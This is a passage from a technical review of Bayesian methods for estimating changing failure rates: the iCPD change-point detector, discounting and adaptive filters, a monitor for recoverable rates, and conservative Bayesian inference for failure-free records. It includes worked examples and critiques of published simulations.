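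The system in the earlier example had 10 failures in 10,000 hours. Its prior rate was between 0.5 and 2 failures per 1,000 hours, with a weight between 1,000 and 5,000 hours. With time measured in thousands of hours, the lower bound is (5 × 0.5 + 10)/(5 + 10) = 0.83 and the upper bound is (5 × 2 + 10)/(5 + 10) = 1.33. These bounds left the downtime check undecided.

This interval is the range of posterior means across the priors the assessor was willing to consider, not a credible interval for the rate itself. An assessor who named a single prior would get an interval of zero width, however few failures the system had. With 10 failures in 10,000 hours and a negligible prior, the 90% credible interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.6 per 1,000 hours, which is more than twice as wide as the IPSP interval. A requirement can therefore be met at every rate in the IPSP interval but not at another rate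 that is plausible given the data.

Zhao and colleagues used the estimator in a simulation of the underwater vehicle that cleans mooring chains. The vehicle could plan to clean or skip each remaining chain, but its plan had to keep the probability of catastrophic damage to at most 5% and use no more energy than its battery had left. IPSP estimated the rate of failed cleaning attempts. Catastrophic damage had not occurred, so a separate estimator, BIPP, was used for its rate. At the third chain, all eight plans that included cleaning it met both limits. After one failed attempt, seven did, and after two, five did. Each time, the vehicle chose a plan that cleaned as many chains as the limits allowed, and its third attempt succeeded. Each plan depended on the current interval, so an interval that lagged behind a change in the failure rate would have led to the wrong plans.

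### Prior-data conflict as a trigger

In the first two of its four steps, iCPD runs the IPSP estimator as usual, then monitors the interval's width and starts a change-point analysis if it grows. A growing interval is a sign of prior-data conflict, meaning the observed frequency lies outside the range from L to U. The table continues the example after the true rate jumps from 1 to 5 failures per 1,000 hours, assuming failures arrive in exactly their expected numbers.

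| Hours since the change | Observed frequency | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 1.56 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 1.92 | 1.53 | 1.94 | 0.42 |
| 5,000 | 2.33 | 1.88 | 2.31 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.95 | 0.45 |

The interval keeps narrowing for more than 3,000 hours after the change, although the true rate is far above it. It starts to widen only once the observed frequency passes 2, the top of the prior range. A formula for the width explains this:

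Width = V(U − L)/(V + t) + Δ × t(V − v)/[(V + t)(v + t)]

Here Δ is the distance from the observed frequency to the nearest end of the prior range, or zero if the frequency is inside the range. The first term shrinks as exposure accumulates, regardless of the number of failures. Only the second term can make the interval grow, and only when there is a conflict, meaning the observed frequency is outside the prior range. The weights must also span a range, because if V equals v, the second term is always zero and the trigger can never fire.

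This trigger's main advantage is that it needs only a few arithmetic operations per observation, so the computationally intensive analysis runs only when there is some reason for it. However, the width depends only on n and t, so the trigger has the same lag as the whole-record estimate.

The delay is easy to work out. Suppose that the system ran for an exposure T at the old rate a and has since run for s at a new rate b. The observed frequency reaches U when aT + bs = U(T + s), which gives

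s = T × (U − a)/(b − U)

In the example the delay is 10,000 × (2 − 1)/(5 − 2), or about 3,300 hours, as in the first section. The delay is proportional to the length of the old record, so after 100,000 steady hours it would be about 33,000 hours and 167 failures. It also depends heavily on the prior range. If a cautious assessor set U at 4 instead of 2, the delay after 10,000 steady hours would rise to 30,000 hours, and with U at 5 or more the average would never pass it. The prior range both expresses uncertainty about the rate and sets the threshold for the alarm, and these purposes conflict because an assessor who honestly reports wide uncertainty also makes the alarm slow.

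Taken literally, the rule also has a problem at the start of a record. After the first yes-or-no observation, the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, which is outside almost any prior range. With a range from 0.2 to 0.4 and a weight from 10 to 300 observations, this single observation widens the interval from 0.20 to 0.22 or 0.25, depending on the outcome. Anyone who programs the method needs to set a minimum number of observations before the trigger becomes active, but Zhao and colleagues do not describe one.

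### Dating the change

The third step uses the order of the events. Suppose that the change came after an exposure x in a record of total exposure w, with N events before it and M after it. The Poisson density from the previous section, applied to each part, gives the likelihood

a^N e^(−ax) × b^M e^(−b(w−x))

The rates a and b are unknown. The coal-mining analysis gave both of them priors and averaged over all their possible values. Zhao and colleagues object that experts find it hard to state a joint prior for both rates and the date, and that such a prior brings in assumptions nobody can justify. They replace each rate with its maximum-likelihood value, N/x for a and M/(w − x) for b. Substituting these makes ax equal to N and b(w − x) equal to M, so the likelihood becomes

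(N/x)^N e^(−N) × (M/(w − x))^M e^(−M)

The total number of events, N + M, is the same for every possible date, so the two exponentials cancel when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. With every date equally likely beforehand, the posterior is proportional to (N/x)^N × (M/(w − x))^M.

Equation 18 of the 2020 paper has e^(−x) in place of e^(−N). This must be a misprint, since the paper's own likelihood for rates, equation 8, leads to e^(−N). The paper also defines N for rates as a sum of times, though it should be a count. Code copied from equation 18 would give answers that depend on the unit of time. Suppose the alarm in the example comes 3,400 hours after the change, and 17 failures have occurred by then since the change. The correct formula makes the true date, hour 10,000, about 7 times as probable as hour 9,000 and about 30 times as probable as hour 8,000 or hour 11,000. With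 x in hours, the printed formula makes hour 9,000 more than 10^400 times as probable as hour 10,000. With x in thousands of hours, hour 13,000 becomes 67 times as probable as hour 10,000.

Using the best-fitting rates, unlike averaging, also makes very short segments look too good. If the last demand on a system failed, the formula for yes-or-no data can treat that demand as a new era with a failure probability of 1, which fits it perfectly. The problem is worse for rates. When a rise sets off the trigger, the record ends at a failure, so a change placed just before that failure leaves M = 1 and a tiny w − x, and the factor 1/(w − x) grows without limit as the change moves closer to the failure. A program can prevent this by requiring several failures after any proposed date.

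iCPD samples dates from the posterior using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, with 5,000 or 10,000 trials in most of the experiments. It then averages the sampled dates to estimate the change point. For a few hundred yes-or-no observations, a program could instead calculate the probability of every possible date, as in the coal-mining example, and avoid sampling error.

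### New priors and the retrospective correction

The fourth step replaces the estimator's priors and corrects its recent output. Each sampled date gives a new rate, calculated by dividing the number of events since that date by the exposure since then. The lowest and highest of these rates become the new L and U. The exposures since the latest and earliest sampled dates become the new v and V. The estimator then restarts from the estimated change point and recalculates every interval up to the alarm.

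In one of the simulations, the probability of an event rose from 0.3 to 0.7 after 500 observations and the trigger fired at observation 690. The new prior range was 0.508 to 0.740, with a weight between 165 and 322 observations. These weights imply that the sampled dates ran from observation 368 to observation 525. The paper does not list the corrected interval as numbers, but the IPSP formulas give an idea of it. If 130 of the 186 observations after the estimated change were events, the corrected interval at the alarm would be 0.58 to 0.72, compared with about 0.34 to 0.41 without the reset. (The same observations shape the new prior and then update it, which makes the corrected interval look better supported than it is.)

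Besides improving current estimates, the correction lets the operator recheck the requirements for the period between the change and the alarm, when the system was working from the wrong interval. The operator can then find out how much energy the system wasted or how many tasks it failed to complete during that period.

However, the rule for the new range is crude, because the lowest and highest values in a sample tend to move further apart as the sample grows. Running the simulation for longer therefore produces a wider prior from the same data. Zhao and colleagues say outliers can be removed first, but a fixed pair of percentiles would give a range that stabilizes as the number of trials increases. A wide new prior also makes the trigger slower to detect the next change.

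### The nine simulated scenarios

To test the method, the researchers generated sequences of yes-or-no observations in which the probability of an event started at 0.3. The prior range was always 0.2 to 0.4, with a weight between 10 and 300 observations. The third column below gives the observation at which the whole-record average should pass 0.4 if events arrive in their expected numbers, calculated from the delay argument above. The last two columns give the published results.

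| True probability | Kind of change | Average passes 0.4 | Trigger | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 at 500 | Large step | 667 | 690 | 504 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 at 500 | Medium step | 1,000 | 976 | 492 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 at 500 | Small step | Never | None | None |
| 0.7 from 500 to 900, then 0.3 | Temporary | 667 | 623, then 1,358 | 499, then 896 |
| 0.7 from 500 to 600, then 0.3 | Short-lived | Never | None | None |
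| 0.3 to 0.7 between 500 and 600 | Steep ramp | 733 | 750 | 544 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 between 500 and 900 | Gradual ramp | 933 | 1,003 | 651 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 at 100 | Early large step | 133 | 131 | 93 |
| 0.3 throughout | None | Never | None | None |

Most of the estimated dates are very good. They were off by 1 to 8 observations for the five sudden changes that iCPD detected, with or without an earlier reset, including the return to 0.3 at observation 900. For the two ramps, the estimates fell within the climb. The researchers describe ramps as outside the model, which assumes a sudden change, and plan to extend it.

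Detecting a change was much slower than dating it. The large step took 190 observations to set off the trigger and the medium step took 476. These delays are close to the calculated ones, and the differences are due to chance. The same large step took only 31 observations when it came at observation 100 instead of 500, because there was less old data to outweigh.

The two misses also follow from the arithmetic. After the small step, the whole-record average rises slowly towards 0.4 but is not expected to pass it, however long the record becomes. In the short-lived case, the average peaks at about 0.37 and then falls. If the events were failures, the first miss would mean that the failure rate had permanently increased by a third without triggering an alarm.

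In the temporary case, detecting the return to normal took 458 observations, compared with 123 for the original rise. After a reset, the trigger compares new data with the new prior range, which comes from a limited number of observations.

When the probability stayed at 0.3, the interval kept narrowing and iCPD raised no alarm. The researchers then forced an analysis at observation 800, which gave a nearly uniform distribution for the date of the change, as expected when there is no change. They call this evidence that false positives do not affect iCPD, but one run without an alarm is weak support for that claim. After 100 observations at a constant 0.3, the observed frequency has about a 2% chance of lying outside the prior range, and the chance that it does so at some point in the record is larger.

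Zhao and colleagues publish one result for each scenario. They do not repeat the scenarios with fresh random data, so they report no false-alarm rate, proportion of missed changes, or figure for how often the new interval contains the true value. When they varied the number of Metropolis–Hastings trials for the large and medium steps, the error in the estimated date of the change stayed below 2% after 2,000 trials. But this percentage is the error divided by the position of the change, so an error of 10 observations counts as 2% for a change at observation 500 and 0.2% for one at observation 5,000. The analysis took less than a second per change on a laptop.

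### More sensitive settings

The researchers tried two ways to catch the missed changes. The first was a sliding window that keeps only the latest 500 observations. With this window, iCPD detected the small step at observation 924, and the new prior range contained the true value of 0.4. Detecting it then took some luck, because the window still held 76 observations from before the change and its expected average was 0.385, below the limit of 0.4. Once a window holds only new data, its average is above 0.4 about half the time, so the trigger would have fired soon anyway.

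The second was a narrower prior range, from 0.25 to 0.35, with a weight between 5 and 150 observations. With this range, the method detected the short-lived rise and dated it to observation 498. The new upper limit of 0.35 is below the average's peak of 0.37 in this scenario. The method still did not detect the return to normal 100 observations later. The researchers attribute this to having little data after the first change, which made the new prior range wide.

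Using both together on the sequence with no change produced four false alarms. If the window again held 500 observations, the frequency within it had a standard deviation of 0.02, so the limits at 0.25 and 0.35 were only 2.4 standard deviations from the true value. In a long record, there are many opportunities for a deviation that large. The researchers consider the effect minor because the interval nearly always contained the true probability, even after the false resets. That is fair if an alarm only causes the interval to be recalculated, but less convincing if it grounds a vehicle or takes a server out of service. Every false reset also discards sound evidence.

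These experiments show that users can adjust iCPD's sensitivity, but not how to choose it. With CUSUM, users can calculate the threshold from a required average time between false alarms. iCPD has no such calculation, and its sensitivity depends on the prior range, the prior weights and the window together. The paper lists a principled way of choosing the priors as future work.

### Comparison with other detectors

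Zhao and colleagues did not directly compare their method with other change detectors. They say a direct comparison is impossible because existing methods estimate single values and so solve a different problem. That is a good reason not to compare the new prior ranges, but it does not apply to detection delay or the estimated date of the change, which every such method has.

In the simulation, iCPD took 190 observations to detect the large step. As a rough comparison, a CUSUM tuned to a rise from 0.3 to 0.7, with a threshold of 10, takes 28 on average if its sum is zero when the change occurs, and its false alarms are about 114,000 observations apart on average. This CUSUM has the advantage of being tuned to the new probability, but that explains little of the difference, because a CUSUM tuned to a rise to 0.5 would still detect the jump to 0.7 in about 40 observations. A CUSUM tuned to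 a rise to 0.4 would detect the small step in roughly 400 observations, while iCPD with its standard settings missed it.

The weak part of iCPD is therefore its trigger. Its other steps do not depend on what raises the alarm, so an operator could use a CUSUM as the trigger and still use iCPD to date the change and set new priors. An earlier alarm would leave less data for those priors. In the scenario with the early step, only 38 observations separated the estimated change from the trigger, and the new prior range was wider than for the same step at observation 500.

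### The underwater-vehicle simulation

The last experiment linked iCPD to PRISM-PSY, a model checker that accepts intervals for rates, and tested both on the ocean survey from the first section. The survey vehicle has several sensors and can switch them on and off individually. Each sensor must make enough accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules for every 10 metres surveyed. After 300 seconds, one sensor slows from 6 measurements a second to 2.

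The trigger came at 358 seconds, and iCPD estimated that the change had happened at 299 seconds. The new interval contained the true rate of 2. When the model checker used this interval, the energy requirement still held but the measurement requirement did not, so the controller had to choose a different combination of sensors. The estimated change time also showed which stretch of seabed the vehicle had surveyed with too few measurements, so the vehicle could revisit it.

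This simulated run shows most clearly why a running system needs intervals that recover, and what the retrospective correction adds. But it is only one run, and the delay was just 58 seconds because the record was short. If the trigger uses all the data since the start, a sensor that had worked normally for 3,000 seconds before slowing down would take about ten times as long to set it off.

The events are also far more frequent than serious failures. The sensor made about 1,800 measurements before the change and 116 more before the alarm. The yes-or-no scenarios used events that happened in at least 30% of observations. The researchers report very similar results for other simulated rates, but none of the paper's experiments involves a rare event. A machine that fails 5 times per 1,000 hours would have to run continuously for more than two and a half years to fail 116 times.

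## Giving older data less weight instead of resetting

An estimator can recover from a change in the failure rate without detecting it, as long as observations count for less as they age. Data from before the change then gradually loses its influence. The operator doesn't have to set an alarm threshold or estimate when the change happened, and there is no risk of discarding valid data because of a false alarm.

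Giving older data less weight suits rates that change gradually or temporarily. As a bearing wears, it fails more often month by month, so no single date divides its record into old and new. Baron and Malov describe electricity prices that spike for several hours or days, for example when a power plant closes, and then return to their earlier distribution. A method that resets has to detect both the start and end of each temporary change, and it can be late in detecting either, as iCPD was with the return to normal.

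### Sliding windows and discount factors

A sliding window uses only the latest part of the record, such as the last 10,000 hours. Zhao and colleagues tried one to make iCPD's trigger more sensitive. A failure counts fully until it leaves the window and then not at all, so the estimated failure rate can drop on a day when nothing happened to the system.

A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, makes the old data fade gradually. Before adding each new block of data, the estimator multiplies both parameters of its gamma distribution by δ. For n failures in a block of exposure h, the update is

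α_new = δα + n

β_new = δβ + h

Data from k blocks ago then have a weight of δᵏ. In a long record the weights add up to 1/(1 − δ), so the estimator effectively uses h/(1 − δ) of exposure. Setting δ to 1 gives the constant-rate estimator, and setting it to 0 for a single step gives a full reset.

With δ = 0.9 and blocks of 1,000 hours, the remembered exposure is 10,000 hours. If the failure rate changes abruptly, the gap between the estimate and the new rate after k blocks is 0.9ᵏ times the size of the change. The gap falls to half the change after 6.6 blocks and to one-tenth after 22. The table shows the estimated failures per 1,000 hours for a system whose rate jumped from 1 to 5 per 1,000 hours after 100,000 hours of operation, assuming failures occur in their expected numbers.

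| Hours since the change | Whole record | Window of 10,000 hours | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 5,000 | 1.19 | 3.00 | 2.64 |
| 10,000 | 1.36 | 5.00 | 3.61 |
| 20,000 | 1.67 | 5.00 | 4.51 |
| 30,000 | 1.92 | 5.00 | 4.83 |

The window looks better only because the table leaves out random variation. Calinescu, Rafiq and colleagues (2014) prove in *Adaptive Model Learning for Continual Verification of Non-Functional Properties* that a weighted average of independent observations has a variance of σ² × Σw²/(Σw)², where σ² is the variance of one observation and the w are the weights. For weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the ratio is 1/19, so the discounted estimate has the same variance as one from a window of 19,000 hours. That window would take 9,500 hours to reflect half of a step change, compared with 6,600 for discounting, but it would reflect the last tenth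 sooner.

Discounting also corresponds to an exact model of how the rate moves. *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data* (Chen, Irie and colleagues, 2016) uses this model to track the number of visitors moving between sections of a news website every half-minute. Each step multiplies the rate by a random factor η/δ, where η has a beta distribution with parameters δα and (1 − δ)α. The factor averages 1, and it turns a gamma distribution for the rate with parameters α and β into one with parameters δα and δβ. With δ = 0.9 and ten remembered failures (α = 10), the factor's standard deviation is about 10%, so an operator who chooses these settings is assuming that the rate typically moves by about a tenth every 1,000 hours.

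Chen and colleagues choose each δ between 0.9 and 0.999, mainly by how well it would have predicted the next count. Their average count is 40 to 50 visitors per link, which is enough data to distinguish between candidate values. A system that has failed twice gives almost no information about δ, so the operator has to choose it by judgement.

### The memory that a rare failure needs

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 hours on average. With δ = 0.9 and blocks of 1,000 hours, the estimate rests on the equivalent of about one failure. It jumps after each failure and falls until the next, even though the true rate is constant, and its standard deviation is 73% of its average.

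To base the estimate on about ten failures, the operator must remember 100,000 hours of exposure, which requires δ = 0.99. After a sudden change in the failure rate, the estimate then takes 69,000 hours to move halfway to the new rate. If the rate had risen fivefold, the system would fail about 34 times in that period. In general, this halfway time is about 0.69 times the remembered exposure, so remembering more exposure to steady the estimate slows its response in proportion.

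### The trap in a failure-free record

Discounting both parameters works badly when there are no failures. Each block multiplies α by 0.9 and adds nothing to it, so α shrinks towards zero, while β settles at 10,000 hours. A gamma distribution with a very small α puts nearly all its probability close to zero, so its upper bound falls towards zero even though the estimator is supposed to be forgetting evidence.

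The table gives the 95% upper bound on the rate, in failures per 10,000 hours, starting from a prior with α = 1 and a negligible β. The last column uses a repair described below.

| Failure-free hours | Constant rate | Both parameters discounted | Discounted towards the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 20,000 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 3.4 |
| 30,000 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 3.1 |
| 40,000 | 0.75 | 0.018 | 3.0 |

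After 40,000 failure-free hours, the discounted bound is about 40 times lower than the bound that assumes the rate never changed. After 50,000 hours, the discounted bound is below 3 failures per billion hours. An assessor who allowed for change to be cautious would therefore make a much less cautious claim than one who assumed a constant rate.

Chen and colleagues noticed this problem in links with no traffic, where the posterior shifts towards lower and lower rates. They discount less when α is small by replacing the constant factor d with d + (1 − d)e^(−α). This slows the shrinkage but does not stop it. In the example above, with d = 0.9, the bound after 40,000 failure-free hours would be about 0.5 per 10,000 hours, still lower than the constant-rate bound of 0.75. This kind of error does little harm in advertising, which their model is designed for, but is not acceptable in a safety claim.

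A safer repair discounts towards the original prior instead of towards zero. If the prior had parameters α₀ and β₀, the update becomes

α_new = δα + (1 − δ)α₀ + n

β_new = δβ + (1 − δ)β₀ + h

The data still lose weight over time, but the prior keeps its full weight. With α₀ = 1, a failure-free run leaves α at 1, and the bound is 3/β. Since β never exceeds about 10,000 hours, the bound never falls below about 3 per 10,000 hours, however long the run lasts. A 10,000-hour window has the same limit, because the t in 3/t counts only the hours inside the window.

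This limit comes from allowing for the possibility that the rate may have changed. An estimator with a memory of 3 million hours, the amount needed to claim less than one failure per million hours, would take about 2 million hours to reflect half of a sudden change in the rate. The repair also introduces an error once failures occur. The prior permanently adds α₀ = 1 to the number of remembered failures, so a system that fails once in 10,000 hours would have an average estimate of two failures in 10,000 hours. This error is on the cautious side, and a prior with a well-supported β₀ reduces it.

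A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the original prior. For n₀ failures in an old exposure t₀, the result is a gamma distribution with parameters α₀ + an₀ and β₀ + at₀. Setting a = 1 pools the old record with the new, and a = 0 discards it. A fixed power is convenient after a software release, when the operator can state once how much the old version's record should count. Lowering the power by a factor of δ at every step instead gives the repaired update above.

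*Power discounting* is a similar method that raises the whole previous posterior density to the power δ. For a gamma distribution, this changes α to δα + 1 − δ, which also stays at 1 when there are no failures. *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (2008) applies power discounting to annual immigration to the United States from 1820 to 1960, with δ = 0.5 so that the estimate can follow the peaks. At that setting, the estimate effectively uses only about two years of data. This is enough for immigration, with its thousands of events a year, but not for failures that happen once in several years.

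### Filters that follow a moving rate

Engineers often write the same idea as a filter. The new estimate is the old one plus a fraction of the latest error:

new estimate = old estimate + g × (latest observation − old estimate)

The fraction g is the gain. A constant discount factor gives g = 1 − δ once the memory is full. An adaptive filter varies the gain, so it can be small while the rate is steady and larger when the rate changes. Filieri, Grunske and Leva (2015), in *Lightweight Adaptive Filtering for Efficient Learning and Updating of Probabilistic Models*, designed one for the changing transition probabilities of Markov models. They argue that most earlier methods sacrificed either robustness or computational efficiency for the other, and claim that their filter resists noise and adapts quickly with very little computation.

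Calinescu and colleagues instead adjust how fast observations age, extending an earlier method by Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq that used a fixed rate. The user sets a tolerable error ε and a small probability p_max of exceeding it. The program uses the variance formula above to calculate how many observations it must keep, about 1/(8ε²p_max). If observations arrive less often, it ages them more slowly per unit of time.

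They tested this on simulated tasks that normally succeeded 96% of the time. In one scenario, the success probability fell to 87% for 8,000 seconds and then recovered. An estimate below 95% counted as an alarm. The results below are for about ten observations a second.

| Method | Seconds to raise the alarm | Seconds to clear it after recovery | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ageing | 570 | Did not clear | 0 |
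| Slow ageing, 0.1% a second | 95 | 2,110 | 0 |
| Fast ageing, 1% a second | 6 | 217 | 54 |
| Adaptive ageing | 26 | 405 | 0 |

Clearing an alarm took far longer than raising it because the limit of 95% is close to the normal value. The estimate has to fall by only one-ninth of the drop to raise the alarm, but it has to rise by eight-ninths of the recovery to clear it. With exponential fading, clearing therefore takes about 19 times as long as raising, however long the memory is. An operator can shorten the wait by using a separate, lower limit for clearing the alarm, at the risk of clearing it too early.

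The adaptive method was not always the fastest of the methods that raised no false alarms. With two observations a second, it took 128 seconds to detect the drop, compared with 76 for slow ageing. These figures come from single runs. A separate test used a constantly varying probability and was repeated 100 times. On average, the adaptive estimate was off by more than 0.05 for 15 of the 36,000 seconds, compared with 61 for fast ageing and 4,791 for slow ageing.

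Its settings are unsuitable for rare failures. With ε and p_max both at 0.05, the memory is about 1,000 observations, but an error of 0.05 is too large to be useful for a task that fails once in 1,000 attempts. Reducing ε to 0.001 lengthens the memory to 2.5 million observations.

Giving older data less weight had another side effect in a simulated health-monitoring service. The program stopped using a service after frequent failures, and while the service was idle, those failures counted for less and less, so its estimated reliability rose back towards the prior. Calinescu and colleagues call this rebuilding trust, and they had the program return to the full prior estimate whenever it resumed using a service. In one case it went back to an alarm service that had not recovered. Retrying can be sensible when a failed request does little harm, but if a dangerous machine has been idle for a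 while, that isn't evidence that it has been repaired. Ageing data by exposure instead of by the clock avoids the problem, because data then keeps its weight while the system is idle.

### A monitor for rates that recover or drift

When a rate returns to normal, both resetting and discounting waste evidence, because the normal rate has to be estimated again. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, estimates the normal rate once, from an initial sample of normal operation, and keeps it as a fixed reference. Each abnormal episode has a new, unknown rate with its own prior.

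The calculation resembles Bayesian online detection, but it also tracks whether the current run is normal or abnormal, and each change switches the system between these two states. Adding the probabilities of all the normal runs gives the probability that the system is normal now. The monitor signals when this probability falls below a set level and stops when it rises back above it. Ross sets the level so that simulated normal operation produces about one false signal per 200 observations.

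In the main test, Ross ran 1,000 simulations in which the failure rate rose fourfold after 100 failures. Each observation was the time between two failures. The monitor signalled after an average of 6.49 failures at the higher rate, compared with 8.20 for a classical detector that Ross had published in 2014. The monitor missed none of the changes, while the classical detector missed 1.4%.

In a second test the rate rose, recovered and rose again, and the classical detector restarted after each change it found.

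| Result | Ross's monitor | Classical detector |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after the first rise | 6.57 | 7.70 |
| Delay after the recovery | 4.56 | 5.55 |
| Delay after the second rise | 5.66 | 6.33 |
| Missed changes, in the same order | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.2%, 0.7%, 1.4% |
| False signals per run | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The test conditions favoured the monitor, which had 50 observations of normal operation before the test began and a prior for abnormal rates centred on 40, exactly the rate after the first rise. With that prior centred on 20, its delay in detecting the first rise was 9.69, longer than the classical detector's. With only five initial observations and a vague prior for the normal rate, the monitor missed 19% of first rises and 11% of second ones. When the rate halved instead of rising, it missed the first change in 77% of runs because its prior was set for a rise. Ross concludes that the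 prior is part of the design and has to reflect the changes the user wants to detect.

For drifting rates, Ross replaces the two states with a range of acceptable values and computes the probability that the current rate is still within it. This is done with a particle filter, which keeps thousands of simulated values of the rate, moves each one at random and reweights them after every observation. In one test, the defect rate rose from 1% to 4% over 60 batches of 500 items, and the acceptable limit was 2%. With the calibrated signal level, the monitor signalled almost as soon as the rate crossed the limit, but it gave an average of 1.6 false alarms before that. Signalling only when the probability that the rate was acceptable fell below 50% reduced the average to 0.26 false alarms but increased the delay to about 3 batches.

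### When discounting beats a reset

Discounting works best when the failure rate changes slowly relative to the estimator's memory. Suppose the rate stays at 1 failure per 1,000 hours for 10,000 hours, then rises evenly to 5 over the next 100,000 hours. At the end of the rise, an estimator with δ = 0.9 and blocks of 1,000 hours gives about 4.6, while the whole-record average is 2.8. A reset during the rise would help only briefly, because the data collected after it would also become outdated.

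Giving older data less weight also works well for repeated episodes that last longer than the estimator's memory, because a missed alarm can't leave the estimator stuck at the wrong rate. When episodes are shorter, neither this method nor resetting has time to learn the abnormal rate, so a monitor that stores the normal rate is more suitable.

A reset works better than discounting when the rate jumps sharply after a long steady record. The CUSUM from the earlier example, with its threshold of 4, would detect a jump to 5 after roughly 1,200 hours and six failures. An estimator that restarted there would be close to the new rate, or somewhat above it, while the discounted estimate would still be below 1.5. The discounted estimate would take 6,600 hours and 33 failures to get halfway to the new rate. It is this slow because the model behind it rules out sudden large jumps. Since η is below 1,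 the rate can rise by at most a factor of 1/δ in each block, or 11% for δ = 0.9, so a fivefold increase would need more than 15 blocks.

Even so, discounting limits how long the estimate takes to reflect a step that nobody detects. If the failure rate jumps from 1 to 5 per 1,000 hours, the discounted estimate reaches a stopping limit of 2 per 1,000 hours about 2,700 hours later, however long the steady record was. For an estimate that weights the whole record equally, the delay grows in proportion to the length of the steady record.

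An operator can also combine the two methods. Chen and colleagues lower δ temporarily when new counts depart from the model's predictions, and *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) uses detected change points to adjust the learning rate of a neural-network filter. If the operator in the step example lowered δ to 0.1 for the second block after the jump, the estimate after 2,000 hours would be 3.2 instead of 1.8. The remembered exposure would drop to 2,000 hours, so the stated uncertainty would also widen. Unlike a full reset, this would keep a tenth of the old evidence in case the alarm was false.

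## Keeping the old evidence under worst-case assumptions

Detection and discounting both depend on observed failures. The protection system of a nuclear reactor may never fail during its service life, so a CUSUM would have no cluster of failures to detect and a discounted estimator would have no failures to count. For such systems, researchers at City, University of London, have developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor keeps the old evidence and accepts the worst result consistent with a few defensible beliefs.

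### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most of this work concerns systems that act on separate demands, such as emergency shutdown systems, so it uses a probability of failure per demand instead of a rate per hour. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes the original version, in which the assessor states a single belief. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief, and they give different posterior means after a run of demands without a failure. The assessor reports the highest of these means.

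The prior that produces it has only two points. It puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst value the belief allows, and the other 10% at a higher value z. If z were close to 1, the system would almost certainly have failed by now, so the clean record would rule it out. If z were barely above 1 in 10,000, it would hardly raise the mean. The z that raises the mean most lies in between, and after 1,000 clean demands it is about 11 in 10,000.

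The table compares the worst-case mean with the mean from one ordinary prior, an exponential distribution that also puts 90% of its probability below 1 in 10,000. Both means are in failures per 10,000 demands.

| Clean demands | Worst-case mean | Mean with the exponential prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

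A modest amount of testing removes most of the initial pessimism, but no number of clean demands can bring the worst-case mean below 1 in 10,000, because the assessor claimed nothing about values below that. After 100,000 demands, the exponential prior gives a mean 12 times lower than the worst case. Part of that difference comes from the prior's shape, which the assessor may have chosen for convenience.

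A different claim has a different worst case. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider an assessor who needs 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p = 10⁻⁸. The developers aimed for a stricter goal, ε = 10⁻¹⁰, and the assessor is 90% confident that they reached it. The worst prior now puts 90% at ε and 10% just above p, where the system misses the requirement by the smallest possible margin and is hardest to catch. After n clean runs, the odds that the system meets the requirement are approximately

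9 × e^((p − ε)n)

and 95% confidence requires odds of 19. This takes 75.5 million clean runs. The rule of three, which uses no prior belief, would require about 300 million.

### The BIPP estimator for failures not yet seen

In their 2023 paper, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to rates per hour with the BIPP estimator, which they used to estimate the rate of catastrophic damage by the underwater cleaning vehicle. The assessor divides the possible rates into bands and gives a probability for each band, without assuming a shape for the prior within it. Engineers already think in such bands, because the safety standard IEC 61508 grades critical functions by ranges of failure probability, each ten times stricter than the last.

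With three bands, the assessor gives probability θ1 to rates up to ε1, θ2 to rates between ε1 and ε2, and the remainder, θ3, to rates above ε2. After a failure-free exposure t, a rate λ contributes to the top of the posterior mean in proportion to λe^(−λt). This quantity is largest at λ = 1/t. Much higher rates would probably have caused a failure already, and much lower ones add little to the mean. Zhao and colleagues' closed-form upper bound can be written as

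ε1 + (θ2h2 + θ3h3) / (θ1e^(−ε1t))

where h2 and h3 are the largest values of λe^(−λt) in the middle and top bands. As the record grows, 1/t moves down through the bands, which gives the bound three stages:

1. While t is below 1/ε2, the most damaging rate is in the top band. The worst prior puts θ3 at 1/t and θ2 at ε2.
2. Between 1/ε2 and 1/ε1, the most damaging rate is in the middle band. The worst prior puts θ2 at 1/t and θ3 at ε2, the lowest rate in its band.
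3. Beyond 1/ε1, both upper bands have their probability at their lowest rates, ε1 and ε2. The contribution from ε2 soon vanishes, and the bound levels off at ε1(θ1 + θ2)/θ1.

In the vehicle simulation, the values for catastrophic damage started from ε1 = 10⁻⁸, θ1 = 0.88, ε2 = 10⁻⁷ and θ2 = 0.10, with small random additions. The table uses the starting values and treats the rates as hourly.

| Failure-free hours | Upper bound, in units of 10⁻⁸ per hour |
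|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 |
| 1 million | 2.9 |
| 10 million | 1.6 |
| 100 million | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 |

The bound levels off at 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ as the clean record grows. The exact worst case, which must be found by numerical search, levels off slightly lower, at ε1. To claim a failure rate below ε1, the assessor would need to add a band of lower rates and justify a probability for it.

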